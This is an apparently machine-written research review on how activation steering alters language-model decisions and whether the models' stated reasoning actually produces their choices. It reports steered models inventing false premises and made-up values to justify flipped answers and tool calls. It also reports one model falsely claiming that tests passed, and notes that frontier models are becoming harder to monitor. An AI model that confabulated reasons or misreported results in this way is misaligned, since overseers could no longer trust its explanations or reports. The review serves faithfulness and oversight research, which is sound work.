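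This explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) but also had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst probe. Gemma 2 2B got only about 62% of these questions right, so it may have been answering partly at random, which no early probe could predict. A low probe score can therefore mean either that the model decides later or that it never decides on a consistent basis.

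Much larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly require recall, a probe on the model's activations could predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before a second model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both the probe and the second model started close to chance and improved gradually. Linear probes on single tokens failed in these models, so the study used probes that pool activations from many tokens. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step and then keep writing steps that leave its probability unchanged.

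A model can still change an answer that a probe can predict. Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning about anachronisms with similar text that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 52% to 78% of cases, although probes predicted its answers on this task almost perfectly.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a further objection to probes placed in the middle of the reasoning. Such a probe may detect the candidate the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. In a synthetic puzzle, they took activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the eventual answer was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, however, the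 probe for the eventual answer was the more accurate of the two. Cox and colleagues' probe is less exposed to this problem because it uses activations from before the model has written anything. They also showed that steering along their directions changes the model's answers, which would not happen if the directions were only correlated with those answers.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

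For the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. They added the probe direction at every token the model generated, with coefficients between -20 and 20. As a control, they used a new random vector for each question, with the same length as the probe direction and at right angles to it.

The probe direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models. In the smaller models, strong random vectors flipped up to about half of the answers, as would be expected if they damaged a model so much that it guessed between two options. A 50% flip rate on a yes-or-no task is therefore not evidence that a vector controls the answer.

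Cox and colleagues then had a judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning behind the flipped answers. It answered two questions about each text: whether any premise was false, and whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. Together these give four categories:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
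| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

Sound reasoning should never occur here, because every answer in the sample is wrong.

The clearest case of confabulation concerns an implausible sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. Without steering, the model states a true premise and correctly answers that the sentence is implausible. When steered towards "yes" with a coefficient of 8, it writes "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", which supports its new, wrong answer that the sentence is plausible. The steering vector is an average over hundreds of sentences about sport, so it is unlikely to contain anything specific to Messi, and the model apparently made up the false premise itself.

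In a case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B read that limes are the cheapest fruit at a stand and had to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest. Under steering, it repeated the clue correctly but answered that the statement was implausible. This answer contradicts the only relevant premise, although the model invented nothing.

Other cases are harder to classify. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was steered weakly towards "yes" and asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, it described this as whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered that it was appropriate. The judge counted the comparison with whistleblowing as a false premise because telling on someone often means reporting something trivial. That is a fair criticism, but a flattering description of an ambiguous act is a milder fault than an invented basketball career.

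### Confabulation, breakdown and the final word

Cox and colleagues present confabulation and non-entailment as the two characteristic failures, but hallucination, which combines a false premise with a conclusion that does not follow, was more common than either. They had the judge classify 200 randomly chosen cases a second time to test its consistency. In the first round, it had labeled 108 of these as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound reasoning. The share of hallucinations tended to rise with steering strength, which suggests that many of them reflect a general breakdown in reasoning.

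Cox and colleagues counter that a model whose reasoning had collapsed could not select the premise required for its wrong answer. This argument works for cases like the Messi one but not for the hallucinations, so the best evidence for confabulation comes from weaker steering, where the text is still coherent.

The judge gave the same label both times in 81.5% of the 200 cases. It was more consistent on whether a premise was false (92%) and whether the conclusion followed (89.5%). Consistent labels can still be wrong, and the 5 cases labeled as sound reasoning must be errors. The judge also had access to the correct answer, which showed that the model's answer was wrong and could have made the judge more likely to label a premise false.

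Cox and colleagues classified only steered answers, which is a more serious gap. Models this small also make factual mistakes without steering, and some of their unsteered wrong answers must rest on false premises too. Without knowing how often that happens, we cannot say how much of the confabulation is due to steering.

Non-entailment may also arise because the vector was still active when the model wrote its final answer. Steering could have left the reasoning alone and changed only the last word, which would produce the same pattern as the limes case. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest stopping the steering just before the final-answer phrase, but they did not try it.

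Two facts suggest that steering does more than make the model prefer certain answer words. The researchers shuffled whether option A or B meant "yes", so the direction cannot simply favour a letter. They also checked which words the directions make more likely, and the recognisable ones included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social judgements. Similarly, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model's choice among tools does not work only by raising the score of a tool's name at the output, because the model makes part of the choice earlier.

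Confabulation is harder to explain as an effect of steering on the answer tokens alone, because the false premise appears before the answer. The vector must have affected the reasoning too. The section "Whether the stated reason is what produces the choice" covers whether the answer then depended on that reasoning.

### Weak steering in a reasoning model

When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model trained to reason at length, GPT-OSS 20B, steering flipped its answers about as often as random vectors did. The probes were also much less accurate than in the other models, except on anachronisms, where they still scored above 0.9. Even there, steering along the direction that predicted the answer had little effect on the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that such a model relies more on the reasoning it writes, because its training rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers.

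Despite this failure, GPT-OSS 20B can be steered. Chen, Siu and colleagues used a single direction to raise its rate of tool calls from 0 to 100%. But calling a tool is a different decision from giving a verdict about a sentence, and they bypassed written reasoning in some of their models. Differences in the task, the use of reasoning or the direction itself could each explain why steering worked there and failed here.

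Some models also correct themselves openly while the vector is still active, though this is uncommon. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task. Llama-3.3-70B stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task in 3.8% of cases. Smaller models did so less often.

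### Tool calls flipped in two reasoning models

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B deciding whether to call a tool. One test was the benchmark When2Call, in which a model may call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the available tools cannot help. The researchers built a second test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixing requests the tools can handle with requests they can't.

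A probe predicted the decision before any reasoning had been written, with a score above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. It became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between calls and other replies, taken before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues added or subtracted it while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. They used 100 new examples for each model, benchmark and direction. At the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on, steering flipped these shares of the decisions:

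| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards calling | Pushed away from calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The strongest coefficient was 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 30 because the activations were much larger.

As a control, the researchers used a vector of similar size from an unrelated decision, whether statements in logic puzzles are true or false. It flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. This result is most informative for steering away from calling, because a model whose reasoning had broken down would often fail to write a valid call, and each failure would count as a flip. General damage could hardly turn a text reply into a well-formed call, so the lack of flips in that direction is less surprising.

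Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, steering it towards calling a tool then flipped only 29% of its decisions. If written reasoning acted as a check on steering, removing it should have made the model easier to steer. The reasoning may instead let the model build a case for the new action. But a model that reasons also generates more tokens while the steering vector is applied, so the content of the reasoning may not be the cause.

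Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When steering towards tool calls flipped Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, its reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens on average. When the decision didn't flip, the reasoning stayed at about 157 tokens. But length is not a reliable sign of a flip. Steering the model away from tool calls on the same benchmark more than doubled the length of its reasoning even when it still made the call.

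In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the decisions that steering flipped had longer reasoning on average before steering than those that it didn't. If models write more when a decision is close, then steering mostly flipped close decisions, for which an honest argument for the other choice may already exist.

### "Play baby Shark"

A user asks an assistant to "play baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that this tool can change the volume but not play a song. It calls no tool and tells the user that it can't play the song.

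The researchers then use a steering coefficient of 12 to push the model towards calling the tool. The reasoning starts in the same way, with the request being about playing music and the tool adjusting the volume. After some hesitation, it repeats both facts and ends with "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." The model then calls the tool with that value.

Esakkiraja and colleagues classify this as constraint override, because the model's reasoning mentions the obstacle but its decision doesn't take it into account. In Cox and colleagues' scheme, the case would be non-entailment, because the two facts the model repeats are true but don't support its conclusion. But the model also made up the number 100, which the user never mentioned, and a judge who gave that detail more weight could reasonably classify the case as invented support.

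Steering in the other direction can lead the model to exaggerate a real but trivial detail rather than invent a reason. When a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model calls the search tool at once. The steered model produces nearly three times as much reasoning, which cites "New York, NY" as the tool documentation's example of a city and raises the concern that the user has not named a state. It then asks the user for more information.

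### Six kinds of change in the reasoning

Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered reply with the unsteered one and assigned it to one of six categories:

- *Confabulated support*: the reply invents facts, default values or user intentions to justify its action.
- *Constraint override*: it acknowledges an obstacle and dismisses it with a weak argument.
- *Seamless divergence*: it argues fluently for a different action, with no visible conflict.
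- *Inflated deliberation*: it hedges or re-evaluates much more than before.
- *Decision instability*: it argues for one action and then shifts towards another.
- *No meaningful difference*: the two replies differ only on the surface.

The table shows the flipped decisions on which both judges chose the same category. None of them fell under "no meaningful difference".

| Model, benchmark and push | Agreed flips | Confabulated support | Constraint override | Seamless divergence | Inflated deliberation | Decision instability |
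|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, towards | 58 | 53 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, towards | 38 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, towards | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, towards | 47 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, away | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, away | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, away | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
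| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, away | 39 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 24 |

Across all rows, the models invented support in 108 of 161 flips towards calling a tool, but in only 4 of 88 flips away from it. When the researchers steered a model away from calling, it mostly hedged or reversed its position before deciding not to call.

Much of this is probably because a tool call needs a value for every required field, and in some When2Call examples the user has left one out. A model that calls anyway has to make the value up, and the definition of confabulated support explicitly includes invented default values. A model can decline to call by expressing a doubt, without inventing anything. So the figure of 53 out of 58 shows that Qwen3-4B often made things up to carry out the new decision, but not how often it invented a fact or a user's wish to argue for that decision, which would be closer to the Messi case.

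The judges disagreed in 7% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. On BFCL, when steering pushed towards calling, they most often disagreed over whether a reply was confabulated support or constraint override, as one might expect from the baby Shark example. Esakkiraja and colleagues compare the judges' agreement with 1 in 36, the chance that two random judges would both pick one particular category, but the chance that they would agree on any of the six is 1 in 6. The observed agreement is still far higher than that, so the categories are usable.

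The judges knew which reply came from the steered model and in which direction it had been pushed, which could have made them more ready to see rationalisation. But they did not see it everywhere. Of the 353 cases where steering failed to flip the decision and the judges agreed with each other, they saw no meaningful difference between the replies in 239 and inflated deliberation in 104.

Models sometimes corrected a false start. When steered towards calling a tool, Qwen3-4B began a reply about an application's version number by writing that it needed a weather function, which it did not have. It then went through its actual tools, found none suitable and declined to call one, as it had without steering.

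### Comparing the two schemes

Cox and colleagues' judge compared each text with the facts and the rules of inference, which tests entailment directly but requires questions with a correct answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues' judges compared the steered text with the same model's unsteered text. This method also works for decisions with no correct answer, such as how much money to give away, and it detects hesitation, which the two-by-two table leaves out.

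The categories overlap only partly. Confabulated support resembles confabulation, but an invented value can count as confabulated support even if it happens to be right, and the judges did not have to check that the action followed from it. Constraint override is close to non-entailment when the obstacle is real. Seamless divergence could include fluent, sound arguments for a different action. Hallucination has no equivalent among the six categories, so a judge would have to put an incoherent reply in some other category.

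For these reasons, the difference between 53 out of 58 and 47 out of 200 does not show that Qwen3-4B confabulates more than the smaller Gemma and Qwen models. The two figures also come from different tasks and steering strengths, and only the first excludes cases on which judges disagreed. In both studies, models invented support for decisions they would not otherwise have made, but this was only one of several outcomes.

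*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment on a production model, Claude Opus 4.1. Researchers forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It normally apologised and called the word an accident. When they added a vector for that word to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional and explained why it had come to mind. This explanation cannot be correct, because the researchers chose the word. They used a vector for a different word to control for the effect of intervening at all. Adding the matching vector only after the reply did not have the effect. In one case the model called its own explanation bizarre and withdrew it.

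### From decisions to traits

A model steered towards a trait may be less likely to invent reasons for its choices. If it gives away more money under an altruism vector, its stated reason can be that the gift will help the other player, which is usually true. Sun and Zhang describe arguments of this sort but did not check their premises. Nobody seems to have applied either of the two schemes to choices that a trait vector flipped, so the rate of confabulation under trait steering is unknown.

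A steered model seems more likely to invent a reason when the trait is unattractive. Developers train models to sound considerate, so a model steered towards selfishness might justify keeping everything by claiming, for example, that the other player is already rich, rather than admit that it wants the money. If nothing in the prompt supported that claim, it would be confabulation. The money games would be a good place to test this prediction because the prompt contains all the relevant facts.

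Traits and decisions are also not sharply separate, as the risk-taking vectors built from a model's own moves showed. Conversely, some of the vectors from Cox and colleagues' social task make words such as "unacceptable" and "prohibited" more likely. Adding one of these might make the model stricter in general, which would be a trait. The findings on invented reasons should apply best to vectors built from choices, and less well to vectors built from advice or descriptions of people.

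Some evidence suggests that false statements can appear without a decision direction. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment, steering against "task badness" led the model to report falsely that tests had passed. These reports gave the model a reason to stop working, but it did not need them to defend a cheat.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) links traits to invented reasons more directly. In its experiments, the model followed reasoning that had been inserted, then often gave a different, made-up explanation. While it wrote these explanations, its activations partly lined up with trait directions for sycophancy and dishonesty. The highest correlations among the topics tested were 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty. These correlations do not show that the traits caused the invention. A researcher could test this by steering along the dishonesty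 direction while the model explains a choice it has already made, and counting the false premises in its explanation.

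## Whether the stated reason is what produces the choice

When a steered model writes that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gives the wrong answer, that sentence may have led it to the answer, or the vector may have already determined the answer and the sentence had no effect. The transcript would be the same in either case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change either the text or the steering while holding the other fixed, and see whether the choice changes.

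### Editing the reasoning

The standard ways of changing a model's written reasoning come from studies that didn't use steering. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then altered the reasoning before asking for the answer. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

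In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The question described a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

The stated reasoning often did not produce the answer. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model got between 82% and 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it may have needed the reasoning more in algebra. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty.

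However, the amount by which reasoning improves accuracy does not reliably show whether a model's answers depend on that reasoning. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to edits to the reasoning than on any other set except algebra. This matters for money games because they have no correct answer, so accuracy cannot show whether the reasoning affected the choice.

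Parts of a chain of thought can also have no effect on the answer while the rest matters. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, studied paragraphs in which Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, began to doubt its solution to a mathematics problem. When forced to stop just before these paragraphs, the model already gave the right answer 42.6% of the time, and in 97% of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. Nobody can edit reasoning that a model never writes down, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

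Edits of this kind show whether a choice depends on the text, but since they don't involve steering, they can't show how much of steering's effect on the choice passes through the text.

### Crossing the text with the steering

To measure that, a researcher can vary two things independently: whether the model wrote its reasoning with the vector added, and whether the vector is active when the model makes its choice. This gives four conditions. In two of them, the model chooses after reading reasoning that it wrote under the other setting. Suppose that the average gifts in a Dictator Game with $100 come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

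| | Steering off at the choice | Steering on at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text written without steering | $15 | $25 |
| Text written with steering | $35 | $55 |

Write *G*(*t*, *s*) for the average gift, where *t* is 1 if the model wrote the text with steering and *s* is 1 if steering is on at the choice. Then

total effect = *G*(1,1) − *G*(0,0) = 55 − 15 = 40

text-borne effect = *G*(1,0) − *G*(0,0) = 35 − 15 = 20

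direct effect = *G*(0,1) − *G*(0,0) = 25 − 15 = 10

interaction = *G*(1,1) − *G*(1,0) − *G*(0,1) + *G*(0,0) = 55 − 35 − 25 + 15 = 10

The last three add up to the total (20 + 10 + 10 = 40). The text-borne effect is how much reasoning written under steering changes the choice of a model that is no longer steered. The direct effect is how much the vector changes the choice of a model that has only its ordinary reasoning. The interaction is the extra $10 that appears only when both the steered reasoning and the vector are present.

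That extra $10 comes from the interaction between the two routes. With steering on during the choice, the effect of the text is 55 − 25 = $30 instead of $20. The text therefore accounts for between half and three quarters of the total effect, depending on how one counts the interaction, so researchers should report all four averages rather than a single percentage.

An interaction is plausible because steering can change how much a model uses what it has written. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) identified a direction that separates reasoning steps that affect the answer from steps that don't. Adding this direction to the activations on a step could make the model use that step, and subtracting it could make the model disregard the step. If an altruism vector had a similar effect on kind arguments, the ones the model had just written would influence its choice more.

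The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the averages were $15 with neither steered text nor steering at the choice, and $55 in each of the other three conditions. The text-borne effect is then $40, the direct effect is $40 and the interaction is −$40. Either route alone produces the full increase, and using both adds nothing. A researcher who tested only one route would attribute the whole effect to it, and so would wrongly conclude that the words explain either everything or nothing.

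Statisticians call this kind of calculation causal mediation analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies it to hints in the prompt, using only chains of thought that do not mention the hint. The direct effect is the rise in the probability of the hinted answer when the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the rise when they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present. This indirect effect corresponds to the text-borne effect here.

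With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was subtler, with black squares marking the correct option in earlier examples. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning the hint changed the reasoning in a way that made the hinted answer less likely.

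If vectors behave like hints, a decision direction should act like the metadata, because it pushes towards an answer without supplying a consideration, and the effect of a trait direction should depend more on the text. Cox and colleagues found cases in which the answer flipped although the stated premises did not support it, which is some evidence that decision directions can affect the answer directly. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the only study to have tested a steering vector in all four combinations of steered or unsteered text with the vector on or off. It examined refusals in one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Steered text alone changed 48% of decisions, the vector alone changed 39%, and both together changed 94%, which is 7 points more than the sum of the separate effects. No comparable figures seem to exist for altruism or any other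 personality trait.

### Mistakes that blur the routes

The condition that pairs steered reasoning text with an unsteered choice is easy to implement incorrectly. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers computed from the activations at every layer. It uses this store, called the key-value cache, to produce later tokens without reprocessing the earlier text. If the steering vector was active while the model wrote its reasoning, it affected the stored numbers. Switching off the steering just before the choice doesn't change those numbers, so the choice still depends on steered activations.

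These cached numbers can strongly affect later reasoning. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the style of the reasoning by changing the cache only once, after the model has read the prompt. Vitenko added a vector only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, which cut the tokens generated on a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. The tokens between those breaks were affected only through the cache and the text already generated.

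The remedy is to paste only the words of the steered text into a fresh run, so that the model recomputes all the activations without the vector. For unsteered text, the researcher does the reverse and pastes the words into a fresh run with steering on. If the researcher adds the vector while the model rereads the text, and not just when it chooses, they must do so in both conditions that use steering.

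In an ordinary steered run, the vector can therefore affect the choice in three ways: through the words, through the stored activations on those words, and through the steering of the final tokens. Recomputing removes the second. Adding a fifth condition, the ordinary steered run with its cache intact, would show how large that effect is. If that run gave $60 on average and the recomputed version gave $55, the stored activations would account for the $5 difference.

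Another difficulty is that models often end their reasoning by stating their choice. If the steered text ends with "so I will give $50", an unsteered model may give $50 to be consistent with that sentence, regardless of the argument. The text-borne effect would then be large even if the reasons had no influence. Ending the text just before that statement, much as Lanham and colleagues truncated theirs, separates the effect of the argument from the effect of the stated amount.

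Transplanted text may also look foreign to the model. In the forced-word experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude usually disowned a word that researchers had inserted into its response. An unsteered model might likewise discount a passionate speech about kindness inserted into its reasoning, and the experiment would then underestimate the text's effect. One control is to replay text from the same condition, such as unsteered text to an unsteered model, and check that the gifts match those of an uninterrupted run.

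All four conditions also need the same mix of games and prompts, because a different mix can look like an effect of steering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that in an early summary, steering seemed to raise a model's error rate from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. This apparent effect came from pooling three types of example, which had error rates of about 0%, 0% and 94% whatever the strength or direction of the steering. Equal numbers of each type give an average of about 31%.

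None of these precautions helps when the model writes its justification after choosing, because the text cannot have affected a choice already made. A researcher could paste the justification in front of a new choice and find that the model gives more, but this would show only that the text can affect a choice when it comes first.

### Steering only the thinking

The closest published test on decisions about money is *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026), which steered models with vectors for emotions such as fear, anger and sadness. The researchers built the vectors from texts labelled by emotion and usually added them to every token the model generated. In a further experiment on Qwen3-4B, they added the vector only while the model was thinking and left the final answer unsteered. They used a coefficient of 40, the top of the range that worked well for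 this model.

They compared the two versions on four measures:

- *Risk-taking*: how often the model prefers a lottery to a certain sum, as the lottery's average payoff goes from 15% below that sum to 15% above it.
- *Utility curvature*: how quickly each extra dollar loses value as the amount grows.
- *Probability weighting*: how far the model treats a stated chance, such as 60%, as if it were higher or lower.
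- *Loss aversion*: how much the model must stand to win before it accepts an even chance of losing between $5 and $14.

Restricting the steering to the thinking changed some details but did not reliably weaken the shift in behaviour. On several tasks, the curves were broadly similar with and without the restriction. Tak and colleagues infer that much of the vector's influence on choice passes through the deliberation and not through the final response alone. They compare fitted curves but do not calculate what share of the effect remained.

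This experiment compares steered text followed by an unsteered choice with steered text followed by a steered choice. It lacks the two-by-two design's condition with ordinary text and a steered choice. The result shows that steering the text alone is enough to produce most of the shift, but steering the choice alone might have been enough too, as in the invented case with three averages of $55.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the words in the chain of thought. Tak and colleagues do not describe recomputing the activations, and if the model continued directly from its thinking to its answer, the cache still held the steered values. The answers were also very short, since many prompts asked for only the text of one option. Leaving a few tokens unsteered after a chain of thought of several hundred may be too small a change to show much. The safest reading is that the vector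 has most of its effect before the answer begins, through the words, the cache, or both.

Turning off reasoning gives a little more evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice. In a Dictator Game with stakes between $5 and $15, steering towards sadness raised gifts in the models that reasoned first, while the effects without reasoning were weaker and less consistent. When models judged how much blame a careless person deserved, steering towards anger tended to raise the blame if they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, vanished or even reversed in some of them. But models that did not reason also did worse on the basic tasks, and whether they took a gamble often depended little on its payoff. A steering vector could therefore have less effect on such a model because the model understands the choice less well, rather than because there is no written reasoning for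 the vector to act through.

### An argument that the stated reason is always false

Even if most of steering's effect passes through the words, a sceptic can object that the words are still wrong about why the model chose as it did. The argument has three premises:

1. A stated reason is true only if it names what made the difference to the choice.
2. In a steered model, the vector made the difference.
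3. The text does not name the vector.

If all three hold, every reason that a steered model gives is false, and there is little point in measuring faithfulness under steering.

Requiring a reason to name *what made the difference* assumes that only one thing did. Suppose a man takes a drug that increases sympathy, then gives money to a hungry stranger and says he did it because she was hungry. He would have walked past without the drug, but he would also have walked past if she had not been hungry. Which cause we cite depends on the comparison we are making. The drug explains why he gave today and not yesterday, and her hunger explains why he gave to her and not to the well-fed person beside her. When people ask for someone's reason, they usually want the second kind of explanation.

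The same requirement would disqualify nearly every reason anyone has given. An unsteered model's generosity comes from its training and a person's comes partly from upbringing, but explanations of a gift usually mention neither. A more reasonable standard is that the stated reason must have made a difference to the choice, and the text must not rule out the other causes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* treats unmentioned hints in much the same way. By this standard, "the other player needs the money" can be true under steering, while "I would have given this much in any case" is probably false.

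A stated reason that omits the steering vector can still mislead. Someone who reads only that the player needed the money would expect the same model to give $55 again, and would be wrong if the researcher had since removed the vector.

Research on people has found both false and incomplete reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who had to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason. The pairs were identical, so any shopper who cited a difference in quality gave a reason that was false even by the weaker standard.

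In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs roughly doubled the chance of the related answer, here Tide. People gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mother having used it. These facts may well have been true and may have helped bring the name to mind, with the word pair adding to their effect. A steered gift could resemble either case, and we can't tell which just because the explanation leaves out the vector.

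The steered and unsteered runs differ only in the vector, so any difference between their average gifts can be attributed to it. A single gift may not be due to the vector. Suppose the unsteered model gives $50 in three runs out of ten and nothing in the others, for an average of $15. If the steered model gives $50 in one run, it might have done so without steering.

A stronger reply is that the vector may strengthen a motive, which then produces the choice. The vector described earlier, which makes gifts depend more on the other player's poverty, is an example.

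Tak and colleagues' gambles show how one could look for this in data. They describe the smallest gain *G* for which a model accepts an even chance of losing *L* with a straight line:

*G* = *a* + *λL*

Here *λ* is the weight of a possible loss compared with a gain, and *a* is a fixed extra amount that the model requires to accept a gamble, whatever the size of the loss. *λ* was about 1 without steering and rose to about 1.5 as fear steering on Qwen3-4B became stronger. If the steered model turns down a gamble and writes that the loss would be too large, the size of the loss did contribute to the choice, and more than it would have without steering.

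Fear steering also produced a positive entry fee, which fits the reply less well. Suppose one model has *λ* = 1.5 and no fee, and another has *λ* = 1 and a $5 fee. Each requires $15 to risk a loss of $10, and each might explain a refusal by the size of the loss. With only $1 at stake, the first requires $1.50 and the second $6. The second model's extra caution depends little on the size of the loss, so that explanation misses most of what changed. Testing only the $10 gamble would not reveal this, because the two models make the same choice there and may give the same reason.

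The strength of the steering also matters. With moderate fear steering, Qwen3-4B still gambled more often as the gamble improved, whereas a prompt telling it to act fearful stopped it from gambling almost entirely. At high steering coefficients, the model responded less to the payoffs, so an explanation that cites them is less likely to be true. The reply about strengthened motives therefore holds for some vectors at some strengths, and each case needs its own test.

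Such a test changes the facts of the case, such as the other player's poverty, while the two-by-two design changes what the model has written about them. A model could respond to the poverty before it writes anything and then report it accurately, so that the stated reason is true even though writing it had no effect on the choice. Conversely, if the model reached its answer through the invented premise about Messi, the text did produce the choice, even though the premise is false.

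### Whether a model can name the vector

The remaining premise, that the text does not name the vector, is true of the steered games and puzzles described so far, but it need not always be. In Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations and asked whether the models noticed one. The researchers used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and identified the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

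In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before the vector had visibly affected its text. This timing matters because a model steered to write about bread could notice after a few sentences that it keeps mentioning bread and infer that something is wrong. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, because any reader of the text could make the same inference. The vectors also did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the reports.

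Other work suggests that models notice an injection more easily than they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what, and they tended to make up a common, concrete concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection without false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as its trained assistant character, and they conclude that the ability comes largely from training after pretraining.

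A model in a money game gets much less help noticing steering, because nobody tells it that its activations may have changed. When researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of an injection in just 2 of the 50 trials that had one. So it is unsurprising that steered models explain their gifts without mentioning a vector, and this omission is not concealment, since they can hardly detect the vector.

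A model might still describe the vector's effect in ordinary words, as people say they acted out of anger without knowing which hormones were involved. Under strong fear steering, Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm shaking" in its reasoning before choosing $100 today over $105 tomorrow. If the vector put the model into a state that works like fear, that phrase comes close to naming the cause. But a vector built from fearful texts would make fearful phrases more likely anyway. Lindsey similarly points out that a model steered towards the word "love" may answer "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about its own state. To count as a report, the phrase would at least have to track the state, appearing when the model's choices become more fearful and not merely when its vocabulary does.

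The experiment with forced words shows that asking a model whether it meant to do something is not a reliable test of whether its stated reason produced the choice. Claude seems to have judged whether a word was its own partly by comparing the word with its earlier activations, which the researchers had altered. An altruism vector active before and during a gift would probably have a similar effect, leading the model to call the gift intentional.

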